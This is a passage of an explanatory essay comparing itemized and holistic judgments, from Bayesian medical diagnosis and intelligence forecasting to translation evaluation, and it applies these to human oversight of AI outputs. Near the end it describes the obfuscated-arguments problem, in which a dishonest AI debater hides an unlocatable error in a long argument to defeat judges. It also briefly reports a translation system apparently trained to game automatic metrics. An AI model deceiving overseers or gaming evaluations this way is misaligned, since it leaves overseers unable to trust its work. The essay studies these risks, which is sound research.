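A smaller study of heart disease compared doctors and the formula on the same patients. According to Herzig, Hirschfeld and Judge asked three experienced cardiologists in 1965 to estimate how common each of 20 to 30 characteristics was in each heart disorder. Each cardiologist also diagnosed 28 patients. Hirschfeld and Judge then applied the formula to the same patients, once with each cardiologist's estimates.

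| Cardiologist | Doctor's first choice right | Formula's first choice right | Truth among doctor's top three | Truth among formula's top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 12 | 21 | 20 |
| B | 18 | 12 | 22 | 19 |
| C | 19 | 11 | 19 | 21 |
| Total of 84 | 51 | 35 | 62 | 60 |

Herzig calls these results similar, which is fair for the top three choices. But the cardiologists' first choices were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the formula, and every cardiologist did better than the formula that used his estimates. The best diagnostician's estimates worked worst in the formula, so a doctor may be good at recognizing a disease without knowing how often its symptoms occur.

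Poor estimates were probably only part of the problem. When Hirschfeld and Judge replaced them with probabilities from the medical literature, the formula's first choice was right for 14 patients, no better than the weakest cardiologist. The assumption that symptoms are independent may explain some of the remaining errors. The doctors may also have used information beyond the recorded characteristics. With 28 patients, these differences are imprecise, but the formula was clearly better at producing a short list than at choosing from it.

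David Gustafson, at the University of Wisconsin, obtained better results with doctors' estimates. He had already used Bayesian methods in his 1966 dissertation to predict how long patients would stay in the hospital after hernia operations, and in 1969 he joined Edwards and others in calling for wider use of such methods in diagnosis. Fischer and colleagues describe his later study of thyroid disease, which compared two versions of the formula, one using physicians' estimates of the likelihood ratios and the other using ratios from a large sample of clinical records. The two versions were about equally accurate.

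One possible reason is the form of the question. The clinicians in Leeds and the three cardiologists estimated how common a symptom is in a disease, the kind of probability the war-warning experimenters had been unable to judge. Gustafson's physicians estimated likelihood ratios, which compare how common a symptom is in one condition with how common it is in another. A doctor might know that ratio well without knowing either frequency.

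Thyroid disease may also suit a formula better than heart disease does. In a study by Boyle and others that Herzig describes, Bayes's theorem correctly distinguished three thyroid conditions in 83 percent of 88 patients, while physicians did so in 77 percent. The scoring rule was strict and could count the formula's first choice as wrong unless it was at least three times as probable as the second. No study has varied the form of the question and the disease separately, so either explanation could be right.

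Gustafson also built a system to predict which psychiatric outpatients would attempt suicide. Fischer and colleagues report that it was apparently much more accurate than the intuitive judgments of clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, but they give no figures, and their source is a conference talk. They put more stress on cost, because estimating likelihood ratios is far cheaper than collecting thousands of records, and for many problems the records do not exist. Someone overseeing a new AI system usually lacks such records too.

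### A formula tested on its own patients

A 1966 study by Templeton and others, also described by Herzig, compared computed and itemized verdicts more closely. Radiologists read the chest X-rays of 231 patients with congenital heart disease. They filled in a worksheet that covered 20 features, such as the size of each heart chamber, and ended with their own diagnosis. A formula based on Bayes's theorem then computed a diagnosis from the features. The radiologists were right in 185 cases and the formula in 183.

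The formula had an advantage in this apparent tie, because the researchers had calculated its frequencies from the same 231 patients they tested it on. It would probably have done worse than the radiologists on new patients.

Another heart study, by Reale and others, shows how large this advantage can be. Their formula used 25 characteristics to distinguish 94 disorders. On the 1,184 patients who had supplied the frequencies, the formula was right 82 percent of the time and physicians were right 73 percent of the time. On 125 new patients, the formula was right 60 percent of the time.

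The formula's most impressive result in that study is also its least reliable. For the 80 disorders with fewer than 12 patients each, the formula was right 69 percent of the time and physicians 37 percent. But those disorders averaged fewer than three patients each, 217 in all. With so few patients per disorder, the formula's frequencies mostly described the same patients the researchers tested it on, so applying it was close to looking up their diagnoses.

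The formula's accuracy on the same patients also depended heavily on the prior odds. When Reale's group reran it with the same evidence and weights but treated all 94 disorders as equally common, accuracy rose from 69 to 82 percent on the rare disorders and fell from 85 to 68 percent on the 14 common ones. An overseer who starts from realistic odds will likewise tend to miss unusual failures, while one who treats every failure as equally likely will raise more false alarms about them.

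In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, by contrast, the formula did much better than the doctors' overall ratings, and the gain came from the combining. Part of that gain may reflect different targets, since the doctors rated severity and the formula predicted survival. The radiologists and their formula had the same task, naming the disease. Radiologists train for that task and can learn whether they were right.

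### Which findings to record

A formula's accuracy also depends on the quality of what people record. In 1963, Rinaldo and others used a formula with eight characteristics to distinguish six abdominal disorders. The characteristics were highly subjective and depended on what patients reported. The formula was right for only 52 percent of 96 patients, and the researchers blamed the unreliable reports.

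More detail does not necessarily help. Homer Warner and his colleagues were among the first to apply probability theory to diagnosis. They added the type and location of heart murmurs to a list of 26 easily recognized characteristics, but this did not consistently improve the diagnosis. Herzig uses their result to illustrate a general conflict between using as much information as possible and using only what people can observe accurately.

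According to Hasman, De Dombal's team checked whether different clinicians interpreted each item in the same way before building its system. The team left out the items on which clinicians differed widely and defined the rest precisely. This may be one reason why the Leeds system did so much better than Rinaldo's. The definitions did not automatically carry over to other hospitals, where doctors used some of the same terms differently. Hasman warns that the system could become dangerous there, because the computer would apply the Leeds frequencies to findings that meant something else.

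Nugent and others used statistical tests to choose items for diagnosing Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder. They began with 19 characteristics of 211 patients, dropped six that did not differ significantly between patients with and without the syndrome, then dropped two more that were linked to others on the list. With the remaining 11, the formula gave one answer a probability of at least 99 percent for 54 of 111 other patients, and it was right about all 54. Doctors could then concentrate on the 57 patients about whom the formula was unsure. An overseer could do the same with AI outputs, but only after checking on past outputs that answers given a probability of 99 percent are right about 99 percent of the time.

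### The computer or the paper form

Other hospitals later used the Leeds system. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) compared periods before and after its installation in eight centers, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Once it was installed, doctors could see the computer's probabilities before deciding for themselves. According to Hasman, their diagnostic accuracy rose from 45 to 65 percent, the rate of operations that found nothing to treat fell by half, and the hospitals saved more than five million pounds.

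These gains are large, but along with the computer, doctors received a structured form listing what to ask and examine, and feedback on their performance. In a critical review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) attributes much of the improvement to the form and some to the feedback. Sutton judges the computer itself to be less accurate than clinicians and says the studies suffer from poor design, bias and selective reporting.

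Hasman rates the Leeds work much more highly but agrees that the form seemed to help, probably because doctors who used it collected more of the relevant information. Herzig reports that de Dombal's team had concluded otherwise after its first three years, finding no evidence that a simple system without a computer could bring a comparable benefit. But the team also found that doctors improved only if they regularly received feedback on their performance.

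Comparing two periods cannot settle this, because the form, the feedback and the computer were all introduced between them. A better trial would give some wards only the form, others the form and feedback, and others all three. If Sutton is right, most of the rise from 45 to 65 percent came from replacing a plain verdict with an itemized one, which a hospital could have done with paper forms alone.

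The form cannot explain the result of the first Leeds trial in the same way, because the registrars and the computer worked from the same findings. The registrars were right 77 percent of the time and the computer 92 percent. If those figures are sound, the gap must come from the counted frequencies and from how the computer combined the findings. The two results are compatible, since a computer can be more accurate than the doctors who use it and still add little to their decisions if they seldom follow it.

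Many doctors did not use it at all. Hasman notes that the desktop version took five minutes per patient, or 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients. The system covered only one complaint, and attempts to extend it to others, such as indigestion and gynecological disorders, made it less accurate.

Overconfidence was another obstacle. Hasman describes a study of a different system, which advised hospital residents on treating fractures. Before consulting it, the residents were more than 90 percent confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60 percent of those diagnoses were correct. People who are that sure will not spend five minutes on a second opinion. An optional scoring tool for AI outputs could go unused for the same reason when a reviewer is confident but wrong. Hasman proposes building such advice into the electronic records that doctors already fill in, so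 that it adds no work.

### Likelihood ratios for intelligence reports

Edwards had designed PIP for intelligence analysts, and some of them tried it. In 1968 Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who had read Edwards's articles and consulted him, published a reanalysis of the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Fischer and colleagues report that PIP might have given the United States significantly earlier warning that the Soviet Union was putting long-range missiles in Cuba. Other studies in the agency, which Zlotnick did not include in his article, had similar results.

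A reanalysis like this is weak evidence. By 1968 everyone knew the missiles had been there, and that knowledge could affect both which reports an analyst selects and how strongly he thinks they point to missiles. Zlotnick also chose a case in which the alarming hypothesis was true, so even a system that exaggerated every report would have given early warning. To know whether PIP gives good warnings, one would have to apply it to similar periods in which nothing happened and count the false alarms.

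Interest in PIP then faded at Zlotnick's agency but had revived by 1978, when Fischer and colleagues wrote. They cite Schweitzer, who combined Bayesian inference with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's.

The method lasted longer at a second agency, where Clinton Kelly and Cameron Peterson introduced it. They looked for ways to make probabilities part of analysts' everyday tools rather than trying to prove that PIP worked. They began by showing analysts how ambiguous their wording was. In one case, two analysts had jointly written that a ceasefire was holding but could break within the next week. Neither had realized that one meant a 30 percent chance and the other meant 80 percent.

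This demonstration persuaded analysts to use numbers, and the agency came to routinely train new analysts in Bayesian techniques. But the benefit it revealed doesn't depend on splitting a judgment, because two analysts who each give one overall probability will discover their disagreement just as quickly.

Analysts had great difficulty splitting their judgments into likelihood ratios, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to the direction of cause and effect. A disease causes its symptoms, so a doctor can naturally ask how often the disease produces a fever. In intelligence, the evidence often causes the event. More troops on the Soviet-Chinese border made a war more probable partly because the troops might provoke incidents that escalated. To estimate a likelihood ratio, the analyst has to reason backward from the war to the troops.

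Suppose an analyst sees a 20 percent chance of a troop buildup, a 6 percent chance of war if the buildup happens, and a 2 percent chance of war if it does not. Before any news, the probability of war is 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.028. The probability of a buildup is then 0.012 / 0.028, or 43 percent, if war is coming, and 0.188 / 0.972, or 19 percent, if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2.2. If the analyst enters this ratio once the buildup is reported, the computer will raise the probability of war from 2.8 to 6 percent. The calculation only returns the analyst's original estimate of the chance of war after a buildup.

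The engineer with the dam analysis would often face this difficulty. If she finds that a formula uses the wrong units, the mistake is a cause of a wrong conclusion, not just a sign of one. She can more easily estimate how likely the conclusion is to be wrong given the mistake than how much more common such mistakes are in analyses with wrong conclusions. For such findings, a rule that starts from causes would suit her better than multiplying likelihood ratios.

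Another way to avoid asking for the likelihood ratio directly is to ask for a probability before and after each piece of evidence, since each pair of answers implies a ratio. The radiologist Lee Lusted and his colleagues did this with physicians who ordered X-rays, and by July 1976 they had about 8,000 pairs of estimates. More than 90 percent of the X-rays affected the physicians' diagnostic thinking, and about three-quarters lowered the probability of the diagnosis that had seemed most important. Busy professionals can evidently answer such questions. But when Phillips used the same method with newspaper editors, most of the implied ratios were much too close to 1, so asking this easier question may bring back the caution that Edwards designed PIP to remove.

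### Why nobody knows whether it helped

Kelly and Peterson's analysts usually saw the odds their likelihood ratios produced, although Edwards had advised against it. Kelly and Peterson knew of the laboratory evidence but thought it unreasonable to hold analysts responsible for a prediction they had not seen. The same objection would apply to a reviewer who has to sign off on an AI system's work. One compromise would be to hide the total until she has judged all the parts, then show it to her without letting her change her answers.

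Peterson and Kelly later compared analysts' probabilities with what happened and found them quite realistic, with a slight tendency to overstate how likely events were. Fischer and colleagues find this tendency unsurprising in people whose job is to warn, since a missed threat does more harm than a false alarm. The result weakens the case for PIP, because if the analysts' probabilities were already close to the observed frequencies, they did not have the strong conservatism that the formula was meant to correct.

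Decisions and Designs, the company that published Fischer and colleagues' review, built a more ambitious system for a major military headquarters. It tracked 120 indicators of a threat and used Bayesian inference to calculate the probabilities of several hostile actions. The first analysts to use it were uncomfortable with such precise results. Fischer and colleagues could not tell whether the analysts distrusted the model or missed the leeway that vague wording had given them. The two explanations call for different responses, because an analyst who distrusts the model may know something it leaves out, while one who prefers vague wording may only want to avoid being caught in an error.

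Nobody had properly tested any of these intelligence systems. The company's model had not been running long enough for anyone to compare its predictions with events, and the events predicted by similar models for forecasting technology and estimating enemy forces had not yet occurred. Fischer and colleagues write that nobody had attempted such a comparison for a real application of PIP, except in Gustafson's medical research. They admit that nobody could say whether these methods had improved actual decisions, or by how much. Commanders would not run their work as an experiment, most important decisions happen only once, and a good decision can turn out badly.

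Fischer and colleagues thought a model needs checking even if it faithfully represents what its user believes. They wanted organizations that make many predictions to keep records for years and look for consistent errors. If analysts' ratios were consistently too high or too low, the organization could retrain the analysts or have the computer adjust their estimates. An AI developer can collect such records much faster than an intelligence agency, at least for outputs such as computer programs, which often succeed or fail within days.

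## Translation errors marked by experts and summed by formula

Machine translation is one of the few kinds of AI output that people have judged on a large scale both in pieces and as a whole. Much of this work comes from WMT, a yearly conference that ranks competing systems on their translations of the same texts. Surgery can confirm a diagnosis, but no comparable test shows whether a translation was good, so researchers compare the judging methods with one another or treat the most careful one as the standard.

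Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) splits the judgment of a translation into judgments of its individual errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out a version in which a professional translator reads each segment (a sentence or short passage) in the context of its document and highlights up to five errors. The translator gives each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and rates its severity as major if it could mislead the reader or minor if it is noticeable but harmless. A formula then adds 5 penalty points for each major error, 1 for each minor error and 0.1 for each minor punctuation error. A segment too garbled for anyone to separate its errors gets 25 points.

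Suppose a German manual includes the warning "Das Ventil darf nicht geöffnet werden, wenn der Druck steigt" (the valve must not be opened when the pressure rises). An AI system translates this as "The valve need not be opened, when the pressure raises."

| Marked text | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "need not" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "raises" | Grammar | Minor | 1 |
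| Comma after "opened" | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

If a second translator misses the comma error and a third misses the "need not" error, their totals are 6 and 1.1. The segment's score is the average of the three totals, 4.4.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. The weight does not measure harm. An operator who opens the valve would consider "need not" more than five times as bad as "raises". The general MQM standard has a "critical" severity for such errors, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because whether an error is critical depends on how people will use the text.

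In direct assessment, WMT's official method from 2017, the rater reads a segment and gives it one overall score from 0 to 100. A rater might give the valve sentence 40, and nobody would know whether the rater had marked it down for the valve or the grammar.

### Better raters or a better method?

Freitag and colleagues took ten sets of translations from WMT's 2020 contest in each of two language pairs, English to German (1,418 segments) and Chinese to English (2,000 segments). Human translators had produced three of the English-to-German sets and two of the Chinese-to-English sets. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors, and each segment went to three of them.

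The MQM rankings differed sharply from WMT's. One of the German sets was a human translation that paraphrased as freely as possible. WMT's raters had ranked it last of ten, but under MQM it came third, ahead of every machine. In the Chinese contest, WMT's raters had scored only one human translation and ranked it last of nine, but under MQM it came ahead of all eight machines.

But the raters had changed along with the method. WMT had used a mix of researchers and translators for German and crowd workers for Chinese, and had averaged less than one usable rating per segment. The crowd workers had also compared the Chinese systems' output with a human translation instead of the original. To separate the effects of the raters and the method, Freitag and colleagues collected two more sets of overall ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, one from crowd workers and one from a second group of professional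 translators. The table shows how many pairs of systems each set of overall ratings put in the opposite order from MQM.

| Who gave the overall ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | 16 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professional translators | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45 (one tie) |

When professionals gave one number per segment, their ranking of the systems almost matched the MQM ranking, reversing only two systems with MQM scores of 2.33 and 2.35. So most of the change in the rankings came from using professionals instead of crowd workers, and splitting the judgment added almost nothing. Some of the professionals' advantage may come from averaging, since three professionals rated each segment but only one crowd worker did.

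Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is still needed to distinguish systems of similar quality. They cite two Chinese systems that were only 0.04 points apart in the professionals' overall ratings. Under MQM the gap is 0.29 points, but MQM spreads all the scores more widely. The eight machine systems span 0.14 points in the overall ratings and 0.82 under MQM, so the gap grows from 29 to 35 percent of the range, a small improvement.

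The two methods agreed much less on individual segments, with a Kendall's tau of only about 0.5 (1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated). Such disagreements average out over a thousand or more segments, so either method can rank systems. But someone deciding whether to print the valve warning has only one segment, and the study doesn't show which method she should trust for it.

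The formula also doesn't make raters equally strict. The harshest of the six Chinese-to-English raters gave an average of 6.27 penalty points and the most lenient gave 3.50. This difference had little effect on the ranking because each rater judged all ten systems on the same documents.

### Marking the errors, then giving a score anyway

In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues tested a method between the two, called ESA for short. Raters highlight errors and label them major or minor, without choosing a category. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 themselves, which makes ESA an itemized verdict. Anyone can also apply the MQM-style formula to the recorded marks to get a computed verdict from the same people on the same text.

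The test used 12 translation systems and one human translation from WMT's 2023 English-to-German contest. A group of 8 bilingual speakers and a group of 10 translators used ESA, and 10 experienced MQM annotators used MQM. Kocmi and colleagues treated an earlier, more thorough MQM evaluation as the standard. The table gives Kendall's tau between each method's segment scores and that standard.

| Method | Bilingual speakers | Translators |
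|---|---|---|
| Rater's own score after marking errors | 0.227 | 0.250 |
| Formula applied to the same marks | 0.170 | 0.236 |

The raters' own scores did better in both groups, even though the standard was a sum of penalties. The new MQM evaluation reached a correlation of 0.189, and WMT's direct assessment reached 0.209. All these correlations are low. For ranking whole systems, ESA and the new MQM evaluation each agreed with the standard on about 74 of 78 pairs. Applying the formula to the ESA marks did worse than either, and direct assessment did clearly worse than both.

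Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, and the results help explain why the formula did worse. ESA raters scored the intact version higher 86 percent of the time, but they marked the random words only 56 percent of the time. They had often noticed that something was wrong and lowered the score without marking it, so those errors were left out of the formula. MQM annotators marked the random words 76 percent of the time, and the scores computed from their marks were higher for the intact version 78 percent of the time.

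Kocmi and colleagues found that counting a major error 4.8 times as much as a minor one best reproduced the raters' own scores. That is close to MQM's 5, so the weights were not the problem. The bilingual speakers marked an average of only 0.45 errors per segment, so the formula gave many segments a perfect score, while the raters could still distinguish a 90 from a 100. The translators marked 1.00 per segment, and the formula came much closer to their own scores.

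This comparison is somewhat biased against the formula, because ESA raters knew that they would also give a score and so had less reason to mark every error. MQM annotators know that an error lowers the score only if they mark it. Still, the overall scores reflected problems that the raters had not recorded, which is the reverse of Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, where doctors recorded useful details that their overall ratings failed to reflect. An engineer who marks errors in a dam analysis may likewise distrust a passage without being able to say which line is wrong, and a sum of her marks would leave out that distrust.

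ESA was also cheaper. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and MQM annotators earned twice as much per hour. By these figures, an ESA judgment cost about 35 percent as much as an MQM judgment.

Raters also agreed more under ESA. Scores from the two ESA groups correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.28 for the two MQM evaluations. But the MQM evaluations differed more from each other in software and procedure, which probably lowered their agreement. When annotators repeated their own work two months later, ESA was more consistent on one measure and MQM on another.

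Expert error marks are unstable, so a score that adds them up is noisy too. MQM annotators who repeated their work marked an overlapping error only about 29 percent of the time. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared separate rounds of human marking on WMT's 2023 data and found an overlap of at most 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical marks.

So the benefit seems to come mainly from searching for errors. ESA, which makes people do this before they score, ranked systems better than direct assessment did, while adding the formula made the results worse. The comparison with direct assessment is less secure, because different people did those assessments.

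### What more time changes

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that the choice of raters matters more than the method. They took eight English-to-Russian translations, one of them human, from WMT's 2024 contest. One group of in-house raters used nearly the same ESA procedure as WMT. A second group, 13 professional translators chosen by a test and an interview, used a new method called RATE, which has five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

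| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT, using ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house, using ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, using RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

With almost the same instructions, the in-house raters marked five times as many errors as WMT's raters. The number rose further under RATE, but no group used both methods, so the increase could come from the translators' skill, the extra time or the method.

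The formula did better here than in Kocmi and colleagues' study. Popov and colleagues counted how many statistically distinct groups each kind of score divided the eight translations into. With WMT's ratings, overall scores produced two groups and the formula produced four. With the RATE translators' ratings, overall scores produced seven and the formula eight, but with the in-house raters' ratings, overall scores produced six and the formula five. Finer separation does not make a ranking correct, since a method could consistently give higher scores for the wrong qualities.

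The RATE results also show how much a ranking can depend on the combination rule. The professionals gave the human translation 87.1 for fluency and 80.8 for accuracy, and gave the best machine 84.1 and 83.7. Averaging the two scores puts the human translation first by less than a tenth of a point. Adding up the errors marked by the same professionals with the MQM formula puts it third, because most major errors concern accuracy. Whether machines have overtaken human translators on these texts therefore depends on how much fluency should count, which neither the raters nor the formula can determine.

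Expert marking is expensive at six minutes per segment, but people may not have to do all of it. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a family of AI evaluators, the best of which detects errors as well as human experts do for about a twentieth of the cost.

### What WMT uses now

WMT has mostly chosen ESA, in which raters highlight errors and then choose an overall score themselves. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers used ESA for 14 of 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two, English-to-Korean and Japanese-to-Chinese. They expected ESA scores to be more reliable than direct assessment because raters can see the highlighted errors when they choose a score. ESA also does not require MQM specialists, who are hard to find for many languages. For the two MQM pairs, the organizers cut documents to at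 most 12 sentences to keep raters from tiring.

Agreement between raters using ESA varied widely, with correlations from 0.17 for English to Maasai to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. Neither the raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted it. The human evaluation still corrected the automatic one. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters. The organizers suspect this was because its developers had trained it to score well on similar metrics.

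For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned a contrastive evaluation based on ESA, in which raters see several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for this design: raters read the source only once, finding an error in one translation prompts them to look for it in the others, and seeing the alternatives helps them judge what a good translation looks like.

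In the English-to-Japanese test, showing raters three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17, an improvement that came from letting raters compare translations rather than from any formula. Raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the saved time may have come from less thorough marking.

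### Long summaries, clause by clause

A summary of a long document is harder to judge at a glance than a translated sentence, so splitting the judgment might help more. *LongEval* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73 percent had no human evaluation of their models' summaries. Krishna and colleagues then had annotators judge faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what the summary states, on two collections of summaries. In one comparison, the standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 when they judged smaller units, such as single clauses, instead of giving an overall rating.

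That is a large gain in agreement, but it could occur without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and its score is the percentage that an annotator calls faithful. If annotators approved each clause at random with 90 percent probability, without reading it, their scores would have a standard deviation of only 6.7 points, because averaging many small answers brings scores together even when the answers are worthless. A better test would plant false clauses in the summaries and count how often annotators catch them with each method, as Kocmi and colleagues did with translations.

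## Book summaries and arguments judged one piece at a time

A translator who marks errors can still read the surrounding text, but some AI researchers hope to do without that context. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that a group of people can reach a hard judgment by answering many small questions, even if each person sees only a small part of the problem. If it is true, people could oversee AI work that is too long or technical for any one of them to understand as a whole.

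Factored cognition resembles PIP, but its questions usually form a tree, whereas in PIP every item of evidence bears directly on the same hypotheses. The top question splits into subquestions, which split again until each is small enough for one person to answer. Whoever answers a higher question has to rely on the lower answers without seeing what they are based on.

An error low in the tree can therefore pass upward. Suppose every claim depends on three subclaims and the tree has four levels below the top. It then contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 judgments. Suppose also that the conclusion holds only if every judgment is right. If each is right 99 percent of the time, independently, all 121 are right only 30 percent of the time. In PIP, other evidence can outweigh one wrong ratio, but a bias shared by every ratio also compounds.

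### Arguments about film reviews

The research nonprofit Ought (2020) tested factored cognition on arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, from subclaims and supporting quotes. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

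Participants who had not read the review judged single steps. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was, assuming all the subclaims were true. Ought combined the judgments by taking the minimum, so it accepted a claim only if every step passed. At least four people judged each step, and the step passed if a chosen percentile of their answers was above a chosen threshold.

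| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51 percent of the time, so the arguments helped. But most of the gain came from showing people quotes. Ought could not tell whether splitting the argument into subclaims added anything.

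Even these figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. For the split arguments, the best choice was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23 percent, so one very skeptical participant could get an entire argument rejected. With the median answer and a threshold of 75 percent, accuracy fell to 55 percent. Skeptics probably helped so much because the other participants were too trusting. For most steps, the average answer was above 50 percent even when the claim was false, and participants disagreed widely about the same step.

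To study the failures, Ought used a more ordinary setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50 percent. At that setting, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine false claims, participants had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that he was excited to see it spread. But he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could rebut only with quotes, and no quote showed that the evidence was missing.

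Another false claim was that a film's characters were high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", but he meant that they were immature adults. Elsewhere he mentioned that one was a college graduate. The evidence against the claim was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal was limited to 200 characters.

Splitting also hid evidence for true claims. In six of the 12 wrongly rejected arguments, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One reviewer described the small humiliations of a decent woman in a way that made the film sound good, though no single sentence was much evidence of its quality. Mistakes by the expert who had built the argument contributed to eight of the 12 failures.

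Ought suggested larger trees, rebuttals in the expert's own words and better quality control, but had not yet tried them. The experiment had no group that read the whole review and gave an overall verdict. Experts who had read the whole review supplied the correct answers, so Ought measured the split judgments against holistic ones.

### Books summarized a passage at a time

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, used a tree of small summarizing tasks to train versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels. A labeler needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, together over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks took.

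The program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. This usually took four rounds of summarizing. At every level, labelers wrote example summaries or picked the better of two, and a reward model learned from their choices.

Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of the model's own summaries. If an early summary named the wrong murderer, a labeler at a higher level was supposed to prefer the summary that repeated the mistake.

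To test the result, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and over 15 percent scored a 5, a score some human summaries also received. But the model's summaries were, on average, significantly worse than the human ones.

The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. If each round of summarizing kept an important fact 80 percent of the time, the fact would survive four rounds about 41 percent of the time.

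Some errors arose because a passage lacked context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the model summarized this as a request for "her hand in marriage". The request is for a dance, but this is clear only from the rest of the chapter, so a labeler who saw only the passage would have had no reason to object.

Other information disappeared because no single passage contained enough of it. A detail in a mystery may matter only once the reader knows the ending, and love or resentment can build through moments too minor for any chapter summary. Labelers who had read the books complained most often that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong ones. It also tended to list events without conveying what the story was about, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency.

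The labelers' judgments seem to have gotten worse higher in the tree. Labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on judgments from the whole tree worked no better than training only on the first group of passages in each book and their joint summary. The last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues list noisy judgments as one possible reason but could not rule out a bug.

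The researchers think it might have helped to let labelers consult the original text when a summary was confusing. They did not try this, partly because their models could take in only about 1,500 words at once. Later models can take in a whole book, but a person who wants to check the summary still needs 12 hours to read the book.

The time needed to judge a whole book is the best argument for splitting the task. In the time needed for 100,000 small examples and comparisons, people could have judged at most 2,000 whole books. But Wu and colleagues did not train a model on whole-book judgments, so the experiment cannot show which use of the time is better.

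### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The errors in the book summaries were accidental, but an AI system trained to win arguments might learn to produce arguments whose errors are hard to find. This matters for debate, an oversight method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge and narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for the judge to settle. The judge doesn't have to check the whole argument, because the honest debater is supposed to lead the judge to the flaw.

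In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people debated physics questions. They described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate, although both knew the conclusion was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano give an example from formal logic. A dishonest debater has to defend a false statement, F. It picks some other statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

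- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Either way, exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

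A judge who looks at any one of these claims should be 99.9 percent confident that it is true. The minimum of these judgments is 99.9 percent, so a weakest-link rule accepts the argument. Multiplying the judgments as if they were independent gives 37 percent, but the correct probability that all the claims are true is zero.

A judge could also have a 0.1 percent doubt about each step of a sound argument with 1,024 steps. The local judgments would be the same as before, so any formula that uses only those judgments must give both arguments the same verdict. More careful judges would not help, because the judgments were already as good as they could be. The judgments leave out a fact about all the steps together, which is that one step in the earlier argument has to be false.

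Checking steps at random works only if the judge can check most of them. A judge who checked 50 of 1,024 steps would find the single false one only about 5 percent of the time, even if they always recognized a false step.

Factoring provides another example of a claim that is easier to judge whole than in parts. A quick mathematical test can show with certainty that a huge number has factors, without finding them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could also factor the number, and widely used encryption relies on that being too hard.

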